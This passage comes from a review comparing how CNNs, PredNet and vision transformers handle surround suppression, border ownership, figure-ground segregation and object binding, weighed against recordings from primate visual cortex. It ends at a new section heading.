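The matching surround suppresses more in both rows, although the second-layer unit prefers horizontal stripes. This result depends on the step that sets negative values to zero. Without it, a vertical centre with a horizontal surround would give 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the horizontal surround would suppress more whatever the centre contained. So a stack of simple layers can produce an interaction that researchers usually attribute to division or lateral connections.

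Pan and colleagues also tested images other than stripes. They optimized the pixels in the centre to make the unit respond as strongly as possible, then fixed the centre and optimized the surround to make the response as low as possible. The resulting surrounds usually resembled the centre, with similar colours or line shapes, or several swirls around a central swirl. This is a prediction for V4 and IT, where nobody had yet searched for the most suppressive surround in this way. In most model layers, visual noise caused more surround suppression than natural texture with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. V2 neurons show the same difference, which similarity between centre and surround does not explain.

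Other results did not match cortex:

- In V1, surround stripes suppress most when they lie in line with the stripes in the centre. The position of the surround made little difference in the networks.
- V1 neurons add up signals over a larger area when contrast is low. Among all the model layers tested, only layer 8 of VGG16 showed this significantly.
- Some units responded to the surround alone.

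*Brain-like visual surround suppression in generic CNNs* (DeForge, 2022) lists much the same matches and mismatches for the same two networks. DeForge also worked on the later paper, so this is not an independent replication.

Miao and Tong had earlier found that surround suppression depends more sharply on orientation for oblique stripes than for horizontal or vertical ones. In *Recurrence is needed to account for the sharper orientation-tuned surround suppression* (2024), they looked for this finer effect in two networks. AlexNet showed surround suppression but no stable difference between oblique and other stripes. CORnet-RT has four blocks, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and each processes its own output again over several steps. Its V1 block showed ordinary surround suppression on the first step, but the difference between oblique and other stripes appeared only after recurrent processing.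 Comparing one network before and after recurrent processing gives better evidence for recurrence than comparing two different networks, though this result comes from a short conference abstract about a single recurrent model.

### Border ownership in a network that predicts video

A unit can show surround suppression without encoding where the object is. The most thorough test of border ownership in a trained network used PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video. PredNet has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. At each time step, signals first travel down from layer 3 to layer 0, which predicts the frame. The network subtracts this prediction from the real frame and sends the error back up, and each higher layer compares its input with its own prediction. In each layer, the units that hold these differences form the error module, and the units that hold the information used to make predictions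 form the representation module.

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox had already found contextual modulation in PredNet (*A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, 2018). Many V1 neurons respond less to a bar when it extends beyond their receptive field, and in monkeys, cooling V2 to silence its feedback weakens this suppression. PredNet's error units in layer 1 behaved similarly. When the researchers set the feedback from layer 2 to zero, the suppression fell by a median of 16% in these units and 33% in the units that receive the signal from below. Feedback therefore contributes to the suppression in PredNet, but much of it remains without feedback.

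Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, applied the border ownership test from the monkey experiments to PredNet. The network had been trained on 4,114 short clips from car-mounted cameras in Germany, and nothing in its training marked objects or separated them from the background.

To map the receptive fields, the researchers showed a single white or black pixel on grey at every position in a 128-by-160-pixel image. They then placed one edge of a 50-pixel-wide square at the centre of the image. They tested units whose receptive fields covered this point and stayed within 20 pixels of it, so the square's other edges, at least 25 pixels away, lay outside the field. They calculated a border ownership index like the one for neurons from each unit's responses to squares on either side of the edge, in both directions of contrast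 and at ten orientations. They counted a unit as selective if its average index was larger than 95% of those from shuffled data, so about 5% of units should pass by chance.

In the error modules, 8.7% of candidates passed in layer 0 and between 20% and 40% passed in layers 1 to 3. The representation modules of layers 1 and 2 also had more selective units than chance would produce, but few of their units were candidates because the units had larger receptive fields. *Border ownership signals emerge in an artificial neural network*, an earlier conference abstract on the same work, adds that the signal grew stronger from each layer to the next. Cortex has a similar gradient from V1 to V2 and V4.

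These percentages do not measure how strong the preference is. PredNet's responses contain no random variation, so a very small preference can pass the test if it is consistent across orientations. The index is also a poor measure of strength, because Ye and colleagues added 1 to every activation to avoid negative values. The index divides the difference between two responses by their sum, and adding 1 to each response increases only the sum. At one moment, a selective unit had an index of 0.015 with the added 1 and 0.68 without it. A better comparison is the unit's response to a square on its non-preferred side divided by its response to one on its preferred side. For the same unit this ratio was 0.56, well within the range for monkey neurons.

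The researchers also trained a new copy of PredNet on sequences that repeated one frame from the same videos ten times. This copy had no significant share of selective units, although its architecture was the same, including the feedback. Border ownership in PredNet therefore depends on learning to predict change. Parts of an object usually move together, so a network that represents which side of an edge belongs to the object can better predict which pixels will move.

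### How closely PredNet's units resemble neurons

Ye and colleagues tested several properties known from monkeys, mostly on the 133 selective units in the error module of layer 2. On average, these units kept their preferred side when the researchers moved the square by up to 30 pixels or varied its width from 10 to 80 pixels. The larger squares are a better test than the small ones, because a 10-pixel square could fit inside the average receptive field, which was about 23 pixels across. Many units also preferred objects over a wide range of directions, up to about 150 degrees, as some V4 neurons do.

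The experiment with a square broken into eight fragments gave a more mixed result. As in monkeys, fragments affected the response more when an edge was in the receptive field, and fragments on the non-preferred side suppressed it more than those on the preferred side. Unlike in neurons, fragments on both sides often changed the response in the same direction, differing only in amount. Ye and colleagues suggest that PredNet lacks the competition between opposed neurons because it has no separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

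PredNet also reproduced the persistence of the signal. The researchers showed the network a square for four time steps, then an edge that could belong to either side. For several more steps, the units continued to signal the side where the square had been, and this signal faded more slowly than their responses to other patterns after those patterns disappeared. When a square on the opposite side replaced the first one, the signal quickly reversed, as it does in monkeys.

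Delay is harder to compare because PredNet was trained on videos with ten frames per second. Each time step therefore represents 100 milliseconds, which is longer than the whole delay in cortex, so researchers cannot use PredNet to check whether its feedback works as fast as the brain's.

To find out whether PredNet uses these units, the researchers fixed the activity of some of them at zero and measured how much the prediction error grew. They compared this with the effect of removing the same number of candidate units that were not selective. With videos of moving squares, removing selective units increased the error more in most modules, whether the video contained one square or several. This was also true when the two groups had similar overall activity, so higher activity alone does not explain the difference.

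The evidence is weaker for natural videos, despite the paper's title. Ye and colleagues used 41 clips from car cameras and report that removing selective units had a larger effect than removing other units only in the error module of layer 2. The clips varied too much for a precise comparison between units with similar activity. Unlike a linear probe, the experiment tests whether the network uses the information, but it shows this only for video prediction. They propose that adding a border ownership module might make object recognition more robust, but did not test this.

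### Networks taught to assign borders

PredNet developed border ownership without being trained to. In *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026) instead trained three feedforward CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) to report which of two overlapping rectangles owned the border between them. They trained some networks on outlines and others on filled shapes.

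Networks trained on filled rectangles did well on outlines, but those trained on outlines performed at about chance on filled rectangles. The outline-trained networks did score above chance on overlapping circles. They also tolerated some gaps in the outlines. Inception-v3 was still more than 95% accurate when every other pixel was missing, but all three networks failed once four or more pixels were missing for each visible one.

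Yip and colleagues then divided the outlines into eight fragments and tested all 256 combinations of present and missing fragments. Only one fragment had a strong positive effect by itself. It lay at the corner of the overlapping region and formed part of a T-junction, where the outline of a hidden object ends at the outline of the object in front. The others had little or a slightly negative effect, although some pairs helped. In the deepest layers, heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the networks' answers also centred on the overlap.

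In the training images, T-junctions were nearly always enough to give the right answer, so the networks that Yip and colleagues trained could do well without learning any other cue. A single square on a plain background has no T-junctions, yet V2 neurons and PredNet units signal which side of its edge the square is on. The trained networks may therefore have learned a narrower rule than the neurons use, but the experiment did not test this with single squares.

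The network's accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of fragments. In monkeys, the response of border ownership neurons rises quickly with the first few fragments and then levels off. Yip and colleagues interpret this as a sign that lateral and feedback connections reduce the amount of evidence the brain needs. They may be right, but they compared the accuracy of a whole network with the firing of single neurons, and the two need not follow the same curve. Their results show that a feedforward CNN can learn to report the owner of a border. They did not record from individual units while holding the receptive field's content fixed, so it is still unknown whether any of the network's units resemble border ownership neurons.

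### A network with the feedback built in

Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes*, turned the proposed circuit of grouping cells into a working model. The model has fewer than ten adjustable parameters and is not trained. Edge detectors drive the border ownership units, which come in pairs that prefer the figure on opposite sides of the edge and receive feedback from grouping units.

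In simplified form, the feedback changes a border ownership unit's response as follows:

*B* = 2*S* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

*S* is the signal from the edge detector, and *g* is the support from grouping units for an object on the preferred side minus the support for one on the other side. If the support is equal, *g* is 0 and the unit responds with *S*. If *g* is 1, the unit responds with 1.46*S* and its partner, for which *g* is −1, responds with 0.54*S*, so their total stays at 2*S*. When no edge is present, *S* is 0 and the unit doesn't respond, however strong the feedback. Context can therefore only adjust an existing response, whereas in some units of AlexNet and VGG16 it could also create one.

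The model's output stabilized after two or three rounds of feedback. Hu and colleagues assume that each round takes about 10 milliseconds in the brain, which gives a delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds, close to the delay measured in recordings. Because this agreement depends on the assumed duration, it shows that feedback could be fast enough but doesn't confirm that feedback is the cause.

On a standard set of photographs in which people had marked the owner of each contour, the model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people and 74.7% for the best of the trained methods in the comparison. The researchers also used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of responses are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, to compare the model with the 13 most consistent V2 neurons from Williford and von der Heydt's experiment with photographs. The average similarity was 0.44 between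 the model and a neuron, and 0.54 between two neurons.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model performs indistinguishably from these neurons. But their statistical test treated differences of up to 0.25 as unimportant, a generous margin for values around 0.5. The model explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the non-noise variation in the 13 neurons' signals, and less in the whole sample. Still, it is the only one of these models that researchers compared with individual neurons on the same photographs.

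The model also cannot show where the brain's feedback comes from. *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (2019) describes another hand-built network, which gets its context from the motion area MT instead of from grouping cells. Both networks produce border ownership because their designers included connections for that purpose.

### What feedforward networks can do without feedback

Ye and colleagues argue that feedforward networks seem to lack the mechanism that brings in context from outside the receptive field. They cite an earlier feedforward network that developed border ownership signals when trained to separate objects from backgrounds. But those signals did not hold across object sizes and appeared to depend on differences inside the receptive field, so they would fail the test used for neurons.

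One network's failure is weak evidence for a general limit. The surround suppression in VGG16 shows that feedforward units can use context too. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (Supèr, Romeo and Keil, 2010) presents a three-layer feedforward model that signals which side owns a border, using only inhibition from the surround. Feedforward networks can therefore have a side preference in principle, although they cannot reproduce the delay and persistence seen in neurons. There is no good example of one that acquired a brain-like preference through training.

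Feedback is not sufficient either, since the copy of PredNet trained on still sequences had feedback and did not develop border ownership. To separate the effects of feedback and moving videos, researchers could train PredNet without feedback on the same moving videos, or cut the feedback in the trained network and repeat the border ownership test, as Lotter and colleagues did for bars. Ye and colleagues report neither experiment.

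The choice of stimuli and units limits the comparison further. Ye and colleagues identified selective units with plain squares, although PredNet had learned from street scenes. Since the border-ownership signal in monkeys is weaker for photographs than for squares, PredNet's units might also do worse on photographs. Requiring a small receptive field also excludes many units in the representation modules, where border ownership could take a different form. Pan and colleagues likewise excluded about half the units in most layers. These choices follow the practice of neurophysiologists and make the tests cleaner, but the resulting percentages apply only to the selected units.

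There appears to be no published test of border ownership in the units of a CNN trained only to classify ImageNet, or of surround suppression or border ownership in the units of a trained vision transformer. The closest work on self-attention, the main mechanism of transformers, is *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024), which uses it in models fitted to recorded neurons. A resemblance to cortex is less surprising in a model fitted to neural responses than in one trained to classify photographs or predict video.

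A test on a vision transformer would need to define the surround differently. Pan and colleagues took the edge of a unit's window as the surround's outer limit, but a transformer unit's window can cover the whole image. Ye and colleagues mapped the receptive field with single pixels, a method that does not depend on the architecture and could be a starting point. The experimenter would still have to check that larger stimuli outside the mapped region do not drive the unit by themselves.

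## Where figure and ground separate inside vision transformers and CNNs

Researchers have used several methods to study how vision transformers organise images, though border ownership in their units remains untested. Some have analysed what self-attention does to image patches. Others have trained probes on successive layers to find where figure and ground separate, and a few have altered parts of a network to see what changes.

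### How self-attention pools similar patches

In each layer, a vision transformer describes every patch by a list of numbers, called a token. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. If the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, self-attention computes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

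*QK*ᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two point in a similar direction. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, keeps these scores from growing with *d*. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so each patch's weights add up to 1. The patch then receives the weighted average of all the values.

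Take three patches with invented tokens. A = (2, 1, 0, 0) and B = (1, 2, 0, 0) come from two parts of a red ball, and C = (0, 0, 2, 1) comes from the grass behind it. For simplicity, let each patch's query, key and value all equal its token. The dot product of A with itself is 5, with B it is 4 and with C it is 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2.5, 2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into the weights in the top row:

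| Patch | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | (1.54, 1.31, 0.10, 0.05) |
| B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | (1.31, 1.54, 0.10, 0.05) |
| C | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 | (0.21, 0.21, 1.72, 0.86) |

The layer adds each output to the original token. The cosine similarity between A and B, the two parts of the ball, then rises from 0.80 to 0.92, while the similarity between A and C, the grass, rises only from 0 to 0.10.

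Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that this pooling is a form of Gestalt grouping by similarity. They compare it to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique that repeatedly adjusts the labels of neighbouring parts of an image to fit one another. Each transformer layer performs one round of adjustment, with the dot product as the measure of fit. Attention in primates also depends on goals and feedback, whereas a vision transformer passes signals only forwards. They reason that self-attention could at most reproduce the automatic kind of attention that makes an odd item stand out.

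They tested this on pretrained transformers from five families. Their grouping images contained rows of small shapes from two alternating groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, orientation or size. For each channel of the self-attention output, they divided the difference between the two groups' average values by the sum of those values. In a standard ViT, this index averaged more than 0.2 in every layer. (A value of 0.2 means that one group's average is 1.5 times the other's.) At least one group of shapes also had higher values than the background, but this difference shrank steeply with depth, which is consistent with the small leak between A and C.

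In another test, one shape in a grid of 49 differed from the rest in colour, size or orientation. The self-attention output usually failed to single out the odd shape, and did worse than chance in most layers of the standard ViT. This is good evidence against treating self-attention as a model of primate attention.

The evidence for grouping is weaker. A channel that responds to red would give a high index for red and blue shapes even without any exchange between patches. Training sets the matrices that produce queries and keys, so an attention head may also learn to match patches by position or by some relation other than similarity. Grouping also cannot determine which group is the figure. Self-attention may pool the ball's patches together and the grass's patches together, but another cue has to establish that the ball is in front.

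### Reading figure and ground from 25 transformers

In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Tangemann and colleagues looked for such cues in 25 networks from 13 model families, nearly all of which included a smaller and a larger version. Each network had learned by classifying ImageNet photographs, matching images to text, filling in masked parts of images, or giving matching descriptions of different views of the same image (self-distillation).

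The researchers trained their probes on MSRA-10K, a collection of photographs that each show one dominant object. For each model layer, a probe takes the numbers *f* that describe a patch and computes the probability that the patch belongs to the figure:

*P*(figure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*f* + *b*)))

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers ignored patches that straddled the object's outline. For each network, they reported the layer that had done best on a separate set of photographs.

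The probes' accuracy on new photographs ranged from 95.8% to 98.2%. This is less impressive given that simple rules also do well, because photographers tend to put a fairly small object near the middle. A rule that uses only a patch's position was right 79.8% of the time, and one that picks the figure by area, given the true outlines, was right 92.4% of the time. The probes beat both rules on every trained network, but probes on untrained networks did much worse.

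To separate shape from texture, Tangemann and colleagues kept the outlines of the photographs and refilled the regions with random textures or plain colours. In some versions they swapped the fillings of figure and ground, much as Lamme swapped line orientations when recording from V1, so that a patch's own texture did not indicate whether it belonged to the figure or the ground. In others they divided the figure into two parts with different fillings.

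They also drew artificial images that isolate one shape cue each. For surroundedness, the background encloses a random shape on all sides. For convexity, a curved edge divides the image and the side that bulges outwards counts as the figure. The figure is a stripe of constant width in the parallelism test, and a column with mirror-symmetric edges in the symmetry test. The researchers applied the probes from the photographs to all these images without retraining them, then trained new probes on each kind of image for comparison. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

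| Test images | Best network | Median network | Best simple rule | Best network, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.2 | 97.4 | 92.4 | n/a |
| Replaced textures | 98.6 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 99.7 |
| Surroundedness | 98.6 | 95.0 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Convexity | 73.0 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| Parallelism | 65.2 | 53.5 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
| Symmetry | 56.7 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 81.8 |

With replaced textures, nine of the 25 networks scored lower than the rule that picks the figure by area, so this test alone does not prove that the probes rely on shape. The surroundedness test is more convincing because its shapes could be small or large, and the small ones never covered the centre of the image, which makes rules about size and position much less useful. All 25 networks beat those rules, most by a wide margin.

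The results support a weaker preference for convex regions than the strong one Tangemann and colleagues describe. The median network was right 63.2% of the time, and its probe was often confident when it was wrong. For 24 of the 25 networks, a constant guess of 50% would have scored better on cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors. Only two networks beat the area rule for parallelism, and hardly any preferred symmetric regions.

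The new probes did far better on these cues. On the symmetry images, accuracy for BEiT-3-L rose from 50.1% with the probe trained on photographs to 80.2% with a new one. The network therefore encodes symmetry, but the pattern of activity that separates figure from ground in photographs does not depend on it.

Probe accuracy on photographs rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle and in some networks fell near the end. Probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but performed only at about chance on the controlled images. They had evidently learned features that often accompany figures in photographs but don't reliably mark them. Testing only on photographs would therefore have made figure and ground seem to separate earlier than they do. For convexity and parallelism, some later layers did better than the layer chosen using photographs.

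In matched pairs, the larger network did significantly better on every test except convexity and symmetry. When textures were replaced, networks trained to classify ImageNet did worse than those trained to fill in masked images or match images to text. Exceptions included DeiT III, a classifier that did much better than the others. The model families also differ in training data and other details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task.

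### Masked autoencoders with and without self-attention

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared a ViT trained this way with an MAE version of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*. They computed the first principal component of a layer's activations, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. Unlike a probe, this method uses no labels. On 1,495 photographs with known outlines, figure and ground separated clearly along this direction in both networks.

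A CNN can therefore separate figure from ground without self-attention. The comparison does not show which architecture does it better, because the researchers present overlapping distributions and give no accuracy for either network. Tangemann and colleagues' results do not show this either, because they tested no CNNs.

Li, Wen and colleagues suspected that this ability requires sensitivity to the overall arrangement of an image, and they built a test of that sensitivity called DiSRT. Each trial contains a photograph and two scrambled versions that keep its local textures but lose its layout. A network is correct if its final-layer representation of the photograph differs most from the other two, and chance is one in three. They gave the same task to 32 people, who saw the images for 0.8 seconds. Most networks trained to classify photographs scored below people. MAEs and CLIP, which learns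 to match images to text, did much better, and some of these models scored above people.

Fine-tuning on classification lowered the score regardless of how the model was first trained. An MAE-trained ConvNeXt scored 69.8% after fine-tuning, but its score rose to 94.6% when the researchers kept roughly the strongest quarter of the activations in some of its layers and set the rest to zero.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove figure-ground information from the whole network. In a CLIP model, it mostly damaged the last few layers. BEiT-3-L had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, yet it was the best of Tangemann and colleagues' networks on replaced textures, surroundedness and convexity when probed at layer 12, about halfway through the model. DiSRT measures sensitivity to layout in general, so a lower score is not direct evidence of worse figure-ground segregation. Li, Wen and colleagues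 call the link between the two correlational.

A later paper from the same group comes closer to the tests on neurons. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked part of an image and changed only distant parts, so the visible surroundings of the gap stayed the same. When they hid a dot from a mirror-symmetric pattern and moved its counterpart on the other side, the dot that the MAE reconstructed moved too. Rotating distant segments of a broken contour also changed how the MAE filled in a missing segment. These are illustrative examples of a network's output, and the researchers did not record from single units. The examples show that distant context can change how a trained transformer completes an image when the local evidence is identical.

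To test the role of the training images, the researchers continued training two copies of one MAE, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on texforms, scrambled versions of the same photographs that keep some texture and coarse form but disrupt the objects. They then showed both copies variants of the Kanizsa square, in which four notched discs suggest the edges of a square that is not drawn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for reconstructing the suggested edges was 0.52 for the copy trained on photographs and 0.26 for the copy trained on texforms.

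The copies also differed on a cross with one arm hidden. The copy trained on photographs favoured restoring the arm, which follows the symmetry of the whole shape. The other copy favoured a straight side, which follows only the nearest edges. As with PredNet and its still sequences, two networks with the same architecture organised the same image differently after different training. The researchers trained only one copy of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

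### The preference for convex shapes in BEiT

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* looks for the parts of a network that produce a preference for convex figures. Arnold and Gröbner studied BEiT, which fills in each masked patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens, which are codes for small pieces of an image. They drew 10,000 darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side, and masked the notch. BEiT usually filled the notch with the figure's colour, which produces a convex triangle, rather than the background's colour, which preserves the concave dart.

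Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final step converts this total into a score for every visual token. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore calculate how much each attention head contributed to either completion:

contribution = (*oW*)figure − (*oW*)ground

Here *o* is the head's output and *W* is the matrix that converts it into scores. In a made-up example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the tokens that fill the notch with figure and 0.2 to the score of those that fill it with ground, it contributes +0.3 in favour of the triangle.

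The running total favoured neither completion through most of the network and shifted towards the triangle only at the end. One head in the first layer pushed it slightly towards the triangle, and some later heads pushed it the other way. When Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the first-layer head's output by 0.3, BEiT's predictions shifted from the triangle to the dart.

This late decision can be consistent with the middle-layer peak that Tangemann and colleagues found, because the methods measure different things. A linear probe can use any direction in a layer's activations, while Arnold and Gröbner looked only at the direction that determines the final choice of token. A middle layer may therefore contain the answer in a form that later layers still have to convert.

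The intervention is good evidence that BEiT's convex completions depend on this head, but weaker evidence that the head specialises in convexity, because changing the first layer alters the input to every later layer. The researchers tested a single network on simple black-and-white shapes, so the head may matter less, or differently, in photographs.

### Which patches belong to the same object

In a scene with several objects, a network also has to keep them apart. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Their best probe was quadratic, which means that it multiplies the features of the two patches together:

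*P*(same object) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)))

*x* and *y* are the descriptions of the two patches, and *W* is a learned matrix. To see why multiplication helps, suppose one feature is +1 for patches of a cup and −1 for patches of a plate. The product of two patches' features is +1 if they belong to the same object and −1 if they do not. The sum is +2 for two cup patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single cut-off on the sum separates matching pairs from mixed ones.

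The researchers used ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. Results for four large networks were:

| Network | Highest accuracy | Position of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (self-distillation) | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| ImageNet classifier | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.13 |

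In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the individual cars. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together, which suggests that they represent an object's category more strongly than its individual identity.

The MAE's poor result is surprising because the MAEs in Tangemann and colleagues' study were among the best at separating figure from ground in photographs. Each photograph had one dominant object, though, so the probe never had to distinguish one object from another. The MAE also does well on simpler images with two objects. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of probe on images of two identical blobs placed close together, and the MAE reached 99.0%, the highest of their seven networks. A low score on cluttered scenes therefore does not mean that a network cannot group patches.

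When Tartaglini and Lepori rotated or shuffled the patches of each blob to break its outline, the probes' best accuracy fell by 6.1 to 11.9 percentage points. It stayed well above chance, so the networks also use other cues, such as proximity. They then found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that gave more weight to a neighbouring patch when the outline continued smoothly into it. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages usually reduced the probes' accuracy more for intact blobs than for broken ones. The researchers call this result somewhat preliminary because their way of choosing the heads was crude.

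A high average score can also hide how far the grouping extends. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance *d* between two patches of the same object. The results closely followed

*P*(same object) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

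The first term decays with distance, leaving *c*. For the self-distilled network DINOv3 on a second collection of scenes, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the first term fell to 37% of its value every 5.5 patches. The average probability dropped from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The probe was trained on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so a value below 0.5 means that it tended to classify distant parts of one object as different objects.

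Some decline with distance is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches usually look alike. What remained at long distances seems to depend partly on object class. The probes recognised two objects as separate 12 to 13 percentage points less often when both were of the same class. The gap was only 5 to 6 points when the patches' features were compared directly. So the probes detect more than raw feature similarity, but a good part of what they detect is local resemblance and object class, not a representation of each whole object.

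### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Suppose a layer contains a unit that is 1 for patches on the figure and 0 for patches on the ground, and every later weight on that unit is zero. A probe on that layer would separate figure from ground perfectly, but removing the unit would not change the network's output. Tangemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how figure-ground information affects a network's other abilities.

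Li, Salehi and colleagues looked for signs that DINOv2 uses its binding information. In the middle layers, pairs of patches that the probe classified as belonging together also tended to receive more self-attention. The correlations were modest (0.16 and 0.20 in the two examples shown) and could arise simply because similar patches score highly on both measures.

Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's activation that carried the binding information, then shuffled that part among the patches of an image. They trained new output stages to label the objects in a scene and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Shuffling reduced the overlap for individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%, while using the correct outlines to replace each patch's binding information with the average for its object raised it to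 37.0%. Shuffling also increased the error on DINOv2's own training task by about 9%.

DINOv2 therefore seems to carry useful information in this part of its activations. The shuffle may also have disrupted other information, because the probe may not cleanly separate binding from features such as colour and texture. Outlining objects obviously benefits from information about which patches belong together, and the researchers did not test other tasks. They state that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance.

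The other interventions leave similar gaps. Tartaglini and Lepori measured how removing heads changed a probe's accuracy, which helps explain how a network builds the information but not whether it uses it. Arnold and Gröbner changed a network's output, but only its completion of darts. None of these experiments measured accuracy under adversarial attack or on changed backgrounds.

The middle-layer peak is also poor evidence that transformers resemble V2 or V4. Such a peak could arise in many networks because early layers have combined little context and late layers have specialised in the training task. Its position also varies between networks, and in the binding study the best layer was an eighth of the way through the MAE but more than three-quarters of the way through DINOv2. Singal found that the decline with distance took a clear form early in DINOv3 and only late in DINOv2, although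 the comparison covered just four layers per network.

Model layers do not correspond to cortical areas in any fixed way, since a transformer patch can use information from the whole image from the first layer. To establish a match, researchers would need to run the border ownership test on a model layer and compare the results with those from recorded neurons.

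## Models and primates tested on the same images

Several groups have shown the same photographs or patterns to artificial networks and to monkeys, people or other animals. Some compared the networks with neural activity and others with behaviour.

### Object borders in V1

A crease in a shirt can have as much contrast as the outline of the person wearing it, but people see only the outline as the border of an object. Papale et al. tested whether V1 responds differently to the two kinds of edge. They used photographs on which five to nine people had drawn the borders they considered important, and gave each patch of a photograph that fell in a receptive field a border score:

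score = Σ *wᵢSᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

*Sᵢ* is the share of people who marked pixel *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is largest at the centre of the receptive field. Patches with scores in the top quarter counted as object borders, and those in the bottom quarter as non-borders. The researchers then compared responses to borders and non-borders of equal contrast.

Borders evoked stronger responses in all three datasets. In four people who viewed 45 photographs in a brain scanner, the effect appeared in V1, V2 and V3. It did not appear in later areas, perhaps because receptive fields there are so large that most contain a piece of border. In two awake monkeys, the researchers recorded from 77 sites in V1 while moving four photographs around the screen, so that each site received about 500 different patches. The effect was present at 64% of the sites in one monkey and 81% in the other. It also appeared in an existing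 set of recordings from 431 neurons in two anaesthetized monkeys.

The researchers then tested whether two current models of V1 could explain the difference. The classical model describes V1 cells as filters for edges of a particular orientation and width. The other model used VGG-19, a feedforward CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv3_1, had been among the best predictors of V1 responses to photographs. For each recording site, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the layer's activations to the V1 responses. They then compared borders and non-borders for which the fitted model predicted the same response. If the model captured everything about a patch that matters to V1, the recorded responses should also have been equal. V1 still responded more strongly to the borders, and the classical model also failed to explain this difference.

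This is the most direct neural comparison so far, but it covers one layer of one CNN from 2014. The fitting method could also have contributed to the failure. The researchers fitted the weights on patches with intermediate border scores and tested the model on the rest, so the fitting data had few clear borders. VGG-19 might contain features that distinguish borders, and the fit might have given them too little weight. In the anaesthetized monkeys, the test also included only the 26 neurons whose responses the model could predict at all. No one seems to have published a repeat with a newer CNN or a vision transformer.

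### Early tuning and late context

In the awake monkeys, the extra response to borders began about 46 ms after the photograph appeared, during the first burst of activity in V1. Feedback usually takes longer to have an effect, so the researchers ran two more experiments to separate the influence of the patch inside the receptive field from that of its surroundings.

In the first experiment, they cut small round patches out of the photographs and showed them alone on a grey screen. Patches with an object border still evoked more activity than patches of equal contrast without one, by more than 20% at some sites. The result also held in the anaesthetized monkeys. Much of the border effect therefore comes from what is inside the receptive field. V1 neurons must be tuned to some local feature of object borders that neither model captured, but the feature has not yet been identified.

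The second experiment kept the patch the same and changed its surroundings. For example, the researchers copied a piece of an elephant's back, including its outline, and pasted it into the background of the same photograph. The patch was wider than the receptive fields, so the neurons received identical content in both places. Across 98 sites, the response was 5% stronger on average when the patch was part of the elephant's real outline. This difference began at 81 ms. It disappeared when the researchers scrambled the rest of the photograph, which preserved its textures but not its objects.

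Only this later, smaller effect is contextual modulation. The comparison with VGG-19 used responses from the first 25 to 75 ms, so it mostly tested the early effect. A purely feedforward network could in principle reproduce the early effect, because it depends only on what is in the patch. VGG-19's failure is therefore evidence that its features differ from those of V1, but only weak evidence about whether a network needs feedback.

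The context experiment is also relevant to networks based on predictive coding, such as PredNet. In many theories of predictive coding, feedback suppresses activity that higher areas can predict. An elephant's outline is easier to predict from the rest of the elephant than from a patch of background. These theories therefore suggest a weaker response to the real outline, but Papale et al. found a stronger one.

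### CNNs, transformers and the timing of EEG signals

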